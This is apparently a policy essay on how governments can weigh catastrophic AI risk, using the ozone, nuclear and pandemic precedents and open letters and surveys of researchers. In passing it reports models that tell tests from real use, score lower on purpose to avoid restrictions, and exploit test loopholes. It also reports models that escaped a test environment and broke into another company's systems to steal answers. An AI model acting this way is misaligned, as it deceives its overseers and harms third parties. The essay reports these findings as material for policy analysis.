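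Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a way to explain this to a minister without relying on one probability. His example is a six-sided die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. One face is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone judging only by the visible faces might put the probability at 1/3, but that number would not show how much is unknown.

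An expert's view then has three parts: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, a judgment based on full knowledge, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which also implies odds of one to three but admits to knowing almost nothing. The first answer gives the minister a reason to fund protection, while the second gives a reason to fund research. Lohn suggests asking every expert to rate separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

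### If AI is a normal technology

The normal-technology objection does not depend on any probability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. New AI abilities take time to affect the economy because companies must build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Organisations also test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would be taken out of use long before anyone put it in charge of a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, often with the help of other AI.

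On this view, the main dangers are entrenched discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power, and policy should build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. The main defences against misuse are outside the AI model. Email filters stop more phishing than blocking a model from writing persuasive emails, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would help against bioterrorists whether or not they used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands, which they call nonproliferation, would leave everyone relying on the same few models and exposed to the same weaknesses.

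The argument is strongest on jobs and weakest on misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted it for the economy but not for safety. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They grant that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They still prefer resilience to restrictions, because rivals can match the most advanced systems within months, so restrictions would gain little time. But they admit that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience.

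Testing systems on minor tasks first is also less reassuring than it was, because a system could pass the early tests that are supposed to expose it. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that a high score would restrict their deployment.

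In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk, Narayanan later defended the theory as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that speed up their own improvement. Williams cites signs of this in an assessment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Williams still doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but thinks the sceptics' best arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

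The dispute matters less for the minister than it first appears. Like people who fear superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules for developers, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and early-warning systems. The two sides disagree about licences and about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Open models spread defensive tools widely, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

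### Small chances of vast harm

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can seem to justify anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. If the harm of extinction includes the loss of everyone who might have lived in the future, no other problem compares. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even if we count only people alive today, a 1% risk to billions of lives seems to call for measures as drastic as stopping AI development.

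One way to avoid this is to assess spending on AI risk like any other public safety spending. For example, Britain might spend £100 million on a programme that cuts the chance of extinction by a thousandth of its current level. The assessment would include only the 69 million people living in Britain and be based on the government's benchmark of roughly £2 million for preventing a death.

| Chance of extinction | Expected British deaths | Deaths the programme prevents | Cost per death prevented |
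| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 6,900 | 7 | £14.5 million |
| 1% | 690,000 | 690 | £145,000 |
| 10% | 6.9 million | 6,900 | £14,500 |

The programme is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above about 0.07%, but not if it is 0.01%. This version of the argument gives no weight to future generations and limits how much spending it can justify.

The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of one thousandth. Another reader of the 2024 essay noted that policymakers need to estimate what an intervention would change, but that it is unclear what would happen in AI without safety work, because companies try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. A programme might duplicate work they would have done anyway, or make matters worse. An advocate who gives a minister a frightening probability without explaining how the money would reduce it has not justified the spending.

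Omaar's particle accelerator example is a fair test of the reasoning. If fear of a black hole had stopped the Large Hadron Collider, physics would have lost a great deal for nothing. But physicists had strong evidence that the collider was safe, since cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions in nature for billions of years. In Lohn's terms, certainty that no catastrophe would happen was close to one, but there is no such natural experiment to provide similar evidence about AI.

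### The race with China

An official may accept these arguments and still object that slowing down would give China the lead. This worry is serious because if a less careful country builds the most powerful systems, the cautious country faces the same danger with less influence over it, and may also be at a military disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues note that governments increasingly see AI as strategically important, and that safety measures become harder to adopt when other countries do not seem to be adopting them.

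Bourgon proposed that a coalition of countries agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, and use export controls to deny advanced chips to everyone outside the coalition. Training the most advanced systems took large numbers of these chips, so restricting them was a practical way to apply pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan think this would not work for long. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the techniques are widely known, and in their view export controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Enforcement would then need increasingly intrusive powers over research and publication.

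*AI as Normal Technology* instead replies that countries have less reason to race than the rhetoric suggests, because most accidents from unsafe AI happen in the country that deploys it. The paper compares this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race of its own. The argument may hold for accidents, but it explicitly leaves out misuse and would not apply to an AI system that escaped control and operated across borders.

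The China objection is therefore strong against a long, one-sided pause, but much weaker against measures that hardly slow anyone down, such as incident reporting, or that protect a lead, such as better security against model theft. China has also issued its own safety framework, which Bengio and colleagues list among new efforts to manage AI risk in a more structured way.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

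Some critics object to discussing AI catastrophe at all. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords would not rule out a catastrophe, but thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

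Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw public concern away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

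The effects of reading the extinction headlines were as follows. The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses that the researchers tested.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
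| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the critics. It narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about what AI could do now. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

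The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which Elke Weber helped to popularise in research on climate change, holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new fear displaces an old one. Covid-19 provided a large natural test. Weber, Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that attention to climate change fell as the pandemic took hold but worry about it did not, so the limit seems to be on attention rather than worry.

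That finding makes it harder to reassure the critics, since their complaint is largely about attention. Hoes and Gilardi let participants raise every rating at once, but officials have limited time to divide among issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open its effects on official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A better test would compare the hearings, staff and grants that governments devoted to present harms before and after the 2023 statement, with spending on other technology issues as a control.

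Until someone does that work, crowding out remains unproven for officials and seems unlikely for the public. Advocates can make it less likely by asking for measures that address both current harms and catastrophic risks. An incident-reporting law, for instance, would cover a discriminatory hiring system and an AI agent that resisted shutdown.

### The evidence dilemma

The minister may now accept that the danger might be real but ask to wait for better evidence. AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in useless or harmful rules, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

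Rules written early can become outdated. Some applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers then found that they could also improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions. A model below the threshold could therefore become more capable than lawmakers had assumed. Waiting is also risky because AI capabilities are growing quickly. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. According to Williams, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. If a law takes two years to pass, the tasks become about 11 times longer at the older rate and more than 100 times longer at the newer one.

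Waiting does not guarantee better evidence either. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most researchers cannot independently replicate one. Companies also have internal systems more capable than those they release, and they disclose little about their training data. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence that developers' existing risk management works in practice, partly because there is little incident reporting and monitoring.

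This favours spending first on measures that produce evidence and that a later government can undo. Legislators can also write a law so that costly duties begin only when a test shows a specified capability. Developers already make voluntary "if-then" commitments of this kind. Agreeing on the capability in advance is difficult because experts do not know which combination of abilities would be enough for loss of control. A model that recognises the test might also fail to show the capability.

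Advocates and sceptics could at least say beforehand what would change their minds:

| Evidence | Would support a higher priority | Would support a lower one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | An AI system in ordinary use evades its operators, and they struggle to regain control | Years of compulsory reporting turn up only failures that operators quickly correct |
| Capability tests | A model copies itself to outside servers, passing the identity checks that stopped earlier models | Progress stalls on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions |
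| Independent replication | Outside laboratories reproduce sabotage or deception without instructions that encourage it | The behaviour disappears in realistic settings |
| Misuse trials | Novices with AI get much further towards a biological weapon than novices without it | AI makes no difference once they need materials and laboratory skill |
| AI research by AI | Several developers show sustained acceleration that AI is driving | Shortages of chips, data or human judgment cancel out the gains |
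| Safeguards | Outside testers keep defeating them | They hold up against well-funded attackers for several generations of models |

A single serious loss of control would count for more than a year with no reported incidents, because it would refute the claim that such a loss cannot happen. A year with no reports proves little if companies do not have to report what went wrong.

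## How earlier global dangers won political attention

The 2023 statement put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments needed years to reach agreements on both, and on two environmental dangers, ozone loss and climate change:

| Danger | Early expert warning | Event that drew attention | Decision | Years from warning | Years from event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear testing | Franck Report, 1945 | Castle Bravo fallout, 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 18 | 9 |
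| Ozone loss | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 | 2 |
| Climate change | US National Academy of Sciences report, 1979 | Drought and Senate testimony, 1988 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 18 | 9 |
| Pandemics | Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, 2019 | Covid-19, 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 6 | 5 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, since scientists had warned about climate change before 1979 and about pandemics long before 2019. The decisions also differ in strength. Kyoto limited emissions only in richer countries, and the pandemic agreement has not taken effect.

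### Nuclear weapons

In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists led by the physicist James Franck advised the US government not to use the atomic bomb against Japan without warning. They argued that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long and that an arms race would follow. In July, 70 project scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking President Truman to give Japan the terms of surrender before using the bomb, but it never reached him. The scientists were right about the arms race, but because their work was secret, they could not appeal to the public, and officials could ignore them without political consequences.

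The public learned about fallout by accident. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Government documents in the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) show that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department then tried to control what people could find out. They failed because a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, came home two weeks later with 23 contaminated fishermen, one of whom died that September. The boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep out spies rather than to protect health.

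The secrecy continued after the story broke. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave a misleading press conference, but he alarmed people by admitting that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city. When a cannery on the American West Coast found radioactive tuna from Japan, the State Department decided not to tell its own embassy in Tokyo. Here a government had produced the danger. It had the same reasons as a company to play down the harm, and it could also classify the evidence.

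Protests spread around the world, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within two months of the explosion. They argued that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up and then break the agreement. Officials who worry about China make much the same argument about AI.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but negotiators dropped a complete ban, partly because they could not agree on how to detect underground explosions. The treaty therefore dealt with fallout, which people feared and could measure, but allowed the arms race to continue through underground testing. The National Security Archive credits Castle Bravo with helping to start the movement that led to the treaty. Its contribution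 is hard to judge because nine years passed between the test and the treaty, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given both superpowers another reason to negotiate.

### The nuclear freeze

Historians know more about the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, because they can read what the White House wrote about it. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. As Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. That autumn, about a third of the US electorate could vote on the freeze, and it won in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

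The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Republican Senate defeated one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Ronald Reagan won 49 states against them. Earlier, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the freeze had won in 30 of the 33 Massachusetts communities that voted for Reagan in 1980. Concern was high and support was broad, but for most freeze supporters the issue did not decide their vote for president.

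The campaign nevertheless worried the administration. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide suggested adopting the word "freeze" to co-opt the movement. That month, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

Wittner argues that the pressure changed policy as well as rhetoric. In his account, the movement and Mikhail Gorbachev, who had met its leaders, together drew Reagan into the arms reductions of the late 1980s. Maar agrees that the movement mattered but stresses how the White House outmanoeuvred it. Politicians won elections by supporting the freeze and then weakened it, and in 1983 Reagan's plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, took away the movement's momentum. Other historians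 credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, a view Maar disputes.

One episode suggests that even an insincere concession can matter. In November 1981, Reagan offered not to deploy new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Many observers thought the offer was meant to stall negotiations. According to a History News Network article, State Department official Richard Burt told an activist that the idea had come from protesters' banners. Six years later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating such missiles.

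An online essay, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protest raised the chance of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15. These are personal judgments, but the gap between the two estimates seems right. The memos are good evidence that protest changed what the White House said, while the treaties also needed a willing Soviet leader, which no American campaign could have arranged. David Meyer, who studies social movements, concludes that campaigns against nuclear weapons worked "sometimes, somewhat, for a while".

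### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light, but in 1974 nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company meanwhile joined other producers in paying for academic research, and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

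Consumers acted before federal regulators did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its sprays, and other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and federal agencies then phased out most of them. Scientists, environmental groups and shoppers had changed national policy against the wishes of the main producer. That counts against the coordination argument's premise that each group is easy to discount without the others, although it helped that shoppers could easily switch to a different spray.

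Attention then faded, much as it does in Downs's cycle. The National Academy of Sciences, which had forecast an eventual ozone loss of 16%, lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes. It had identified several, but they were toxic or expensive, and no customer would pay more while CFCs were legal.

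In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers had expected ozone to decline slowly over decades, and they disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In a position statement that September, DuPont supported a worldwide limit on emissions, though it still saw no immediate danger. The company said alternatives could be on the market in volume in about five years if governments provided the incentives.

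Maxwell and Briscoe think profit explains much of this change. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Only a few large companies had the skill to make the substitutes. Refrigerator owners would hardly notice the increase, since the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's price. But the market for substitutes would exist only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere, and DuPont feared that strict rules in the United States alone would help its European rivals.

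DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. That explanation is hard to separate from the commercial one, because the company's internal scientific review and its commercial reasoning came in the same few months. Still, DuPont changed its position while the cause of the ozone hole was in dispute, after a decade of asking others to wait for certainty.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after the report of the ozone hole. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* (1988) lists the terms as a freeze at 1986 levels, a 20% cut by mid-1994 and another 30% by mid-1999. Strong evidence that chlorine had caused the hole came only after the signing, when aircraft measured chlorine compounds over Antarctica. Negotiators acted on incomplete evidence by starting with modest cuts they could tighten later.

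In March 1988 an expert panel found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. David Doniger, an environmental lawyer, called this "a late conversion" in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988). In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), the Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of global production of these chemicals.

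The remedy was also easier than the industry had expected. Electronics companies, for example, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's substitute.

### Climate change

Smith (1998) compared DuPont's early denials with the behaviour of several oil companies in the 1990s. Unlike DuPont, the oil companies did not change their position in that decade, and governments moved much more slowly.

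On June 23, 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the Earth's warming was not a natural variation. That year two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess climate research and whose member governments approve its summaries line by line. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but it set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

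Disagreement among experts was not the obstacle to climate action. In 1995 the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on the climate, and its later reports were more certain. Telling people that experts agree may change their beliefs, but it does not lower the cost of replacing fossil fuels.

The oil industry's own scientists were part of the agreement. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's staff. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Ten of the projections were consistent with the temperatures later observed, and 12 were consistent after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels. On average, they forecast 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent models.

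Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means a perfect match and zero means the projection did no better than predicting no change. Projections from ExxonMobil's own models averaged 72%. Hansen's 1988 projections scored between 38% and 66%.

In public, the company emphasised doubt. In 2000, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. Company scientists had predicted that researchers would first be able to detect human-caused warming in 2000, give or take five years.

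Two of the three researchers have advised plaintiffs in lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral, but they used a standard method and public documents that others can check. A better objection is that "concealment" is too simple a word, because five of the 12 documents were papers in scientific journals, which anyone could read. But ExxonMobil did keep from the public how far its own experts agreed with the scientists its executives were questioning.

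If oil companies had been candid, governments would have learned little new about the climate, since outside scientists already knew as much. Their candour might still have mattered politically by removing an influential source of doubt. Concealment by an AI developer could do more damage, because outsiders cannot repeat tests on a model that the company has not released. Some AI executives have also publicly signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, whereas no oil executive in 1990 signed a similar statement about oil. The oil precedent is therefore less relevant to denying the danger of AI than to withholding particular test results or reports of incidents.

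Money probably explains more of the delay than secrecy does. DuPont could sell a more profitable substitute, while an oil company that gave up oil would have lost most of its business. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder than ozone policy because particular groups would bear heavy costs while everyone shared the benefits.

### Pandemics

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 had each prompted similar warnings. Within months of the board's warning, Covid-19 was spreading in Wuhan. There was concealment even though no industry was selling the cause of the harm. In January 2020 local police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor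 who had warned colleagues about the disease.

US relief laws then provided about $4.6 trillion, most of it to support households, businesses and public services through the crisis. In 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years, less than 2% of the relief total, to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not approve it.

International talks were slow too. WHO members took more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that the committee vote the day before was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States had already left the talks. But negotiators had left for a later annex the hardest question, which was how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and who gets the resulting vaccines. The agreement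 cannot take effect without that annex, as The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) explains.

Countries missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex. In June the WHO published an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), which argued that the world "must finish what it started". In November members were aiming for May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Almost seven years after the first COVID-19 cases, no country can yet sign the agreement.

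Fading attention is only part of the explanation. Poorer countries that provide samples want a guaranteed share of the vaccines, and countries with large drug companies are reluctant to promise one. That conflict would also have existed in 2021, though leaders might have conceded more to settle it while their hospitals were full. The disaster did have some lasting effect, since members also raised their WHO fees by 20% at the assembly that adopted the agreement, according to the WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025).

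### Which conditions AI risk shares

Four conditions seem to have made action easier, and ozone had all of them by 1987:

| Condition | Nuclear testing | Ozone | Climate | Pandemics | AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurable harm | Radiation in people and fish | Yes, from 1985 | Yes, but gradual | Yes, once an outbreak begins | Not yet for a catastrophe |
| Affordable remedy | Testing underground | Substitutes | Not in 1988 | Cheap next to the damage | For some measures only |
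| Few producers | Four countries had tested by 1963 | A handful of large companies | No | No producer to regulate | Few at the frontier, more close behind |
| Visible event | Castle Bravo | The ozone hole | Drought of 1988 | Covid-19 | No catastrophe |

The ozone hole showed that governments could act on measured harm before anyone could count the victims. Scientific instruments had detected the hole, but no one could yet count the extra skin cancers. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a repeatable test result, such as a model escaping its operators' control under realistic conditions. Such a result would persuade fewer people than the ozone hole did if critics could blame the design of the test.

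Castle Bravo and the ozone hole also surprised the experts, because each was worse than they had calculated. Such events are harder to dismiss as more warnings from the same people. But Covid-19 was far more visible than either, and governments still have not finished the agreement it prompted. A shocking event seems to help most when a cheap and specific remedy is ready, as Kingdon's account of policy windows suggests.

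For AI, incident reporting and outside testing are fairly cheap, but superintelligence has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, because there is no known way to get its benefits without the danger. The ozone case is somewhat encouraging, since the substitutes looked hopelessly expensive until regulation created a market for them. However, chemists had already identified the compounds, whereas AI researchers do not yet know what a reliable method of control would look like.

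The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that would gain from regulation, to form what they call a coalition of "the green and the greedy". A developer with better safeguards than its rivals might well profit from compulsory testing. Its support would increase suspicion that it wanted to shut out competitors, but DuPont faced the same suspicion and the Montreal Protocol still worked. The advantage shrinks as cheaper and openly available models catch up, because AI would then have many producers, as greenhouse gases do.

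AI differs from all four dangers in other ways. CFCs could be replaced with other chemicals that kept food cold, but an ability that makes an AI system useful, such as finding weaknesses in software, can also make it dangerous. AI also leaves governments less time to act. Even the 28 months between the report of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol is a long time at the pace of AI improvement that METR has measured. Governments could learn from a serious but limited accident, but the visible event that prompts them to act might itself be a permanent loss of control, when it would be too late.

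The cases give the coordination argument only modest support. Scientists acting alone in 1945 achieved nothing, but scientists and consumers got most CFC aerosols off the American market while DuPont was still resisting. DuPont later joined them for its own reasons. Campaigners had helped create the threat of regulation that made it worthwhile for DuPont to change its position, but the ozone hole and poor profits on CFCs, which also influenced the company, were not part of their plan.

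Four cases cannot show that any of these conditions causes governments to act. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and at most four of those combinations appear here. Ozone met every condition, so it cannot show which ones mattered. All four dangers are also famous, so the sample leaves out dangers that met the same conditions but never won attention. And it is easy to call a remedy "affordable" after it has worked. A fairer test would start with dangers that experts considered serious in, say, 1970, and have researchers rate the conditions for each one without knowing what governments later did.

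## Establishing what AI researchers agree on

Governments acting on climate change could consult a scientific body that summarised what specialists believed. Officials working on AI at first had only joint statements, open letters and surveys, until official assessments began in 2024. All of these sources can mislead. Only people who agree with a statement sign it, so the number of signatures doesn't show how common a view is. A survey can measure that if enough of the researchers it reaches reply. An assessment explains the evidence behind a view, but it takes months to write and depends heavily on who picks the authors.

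### What researchers will sign

The drafters of a joint statement must decide how specific to be about the danger and the remedy. The 2023 consensus statement warned of extinction but proposed no remedy, and the heads of three frontier developers signed it. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the three company heads did not, and none of their companies paused.

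In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its more than 100,000 signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The heads of the three developers again did not sign, and no government introduced the ban. The organisers did not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

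A drastic demand can attract many signatures when anyone can sign, so a vague text does not always get more. But a drastic demand is less likely to attract people whose companies would have to carry it out, and the 2023 statement made news because such people signed it.

Staff at frontier AI developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026, with wording that some company leaders could accept. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask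 the US for a way to pace AI*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By August 2 the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

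Only a small share of each company's staff had signed the letter by the first evening. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an estimate of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These low shares do not show disagreement, since people who agreed may not have seen the letter yet or may have had reasons to keep quiet, but nobody can infer from the letter what most staff think.

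The letter names a kind of remedy but never mentions extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose critique thezvi reprints, objected to the phrase "address emerging risks" because he suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while signatories meant AI that might replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was worthwhile, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. As a result, an official who wants to know what the signatories fear will not find a clear answer in the text.

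OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies' support made it more credible that they would accept the request, but made the letter less credible as independent testimony from their staff. Officials could also quote other texts. Days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the administration to protect open-source AI, as The AI Daily Brief noted. On the day the pacing letter appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available superintelligence as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

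The government's response is harder to determine. On September 13 President Trump rejected a stronger demand, Amodei's call the day before for the industry to slow down. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and worried about losing the lead to China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive. On September 29 the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A week later, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, a new task force under the director of national intelligence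 had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Amodei's call and a researcher's widely reported warning had also come by then, so the letter's own effect is impossible to isolate.

### What surveys find

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It is now mostly of historical interest, since they collected the answers in late 2023. They invited people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15%. Different respondents got different versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

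| What would cause it | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
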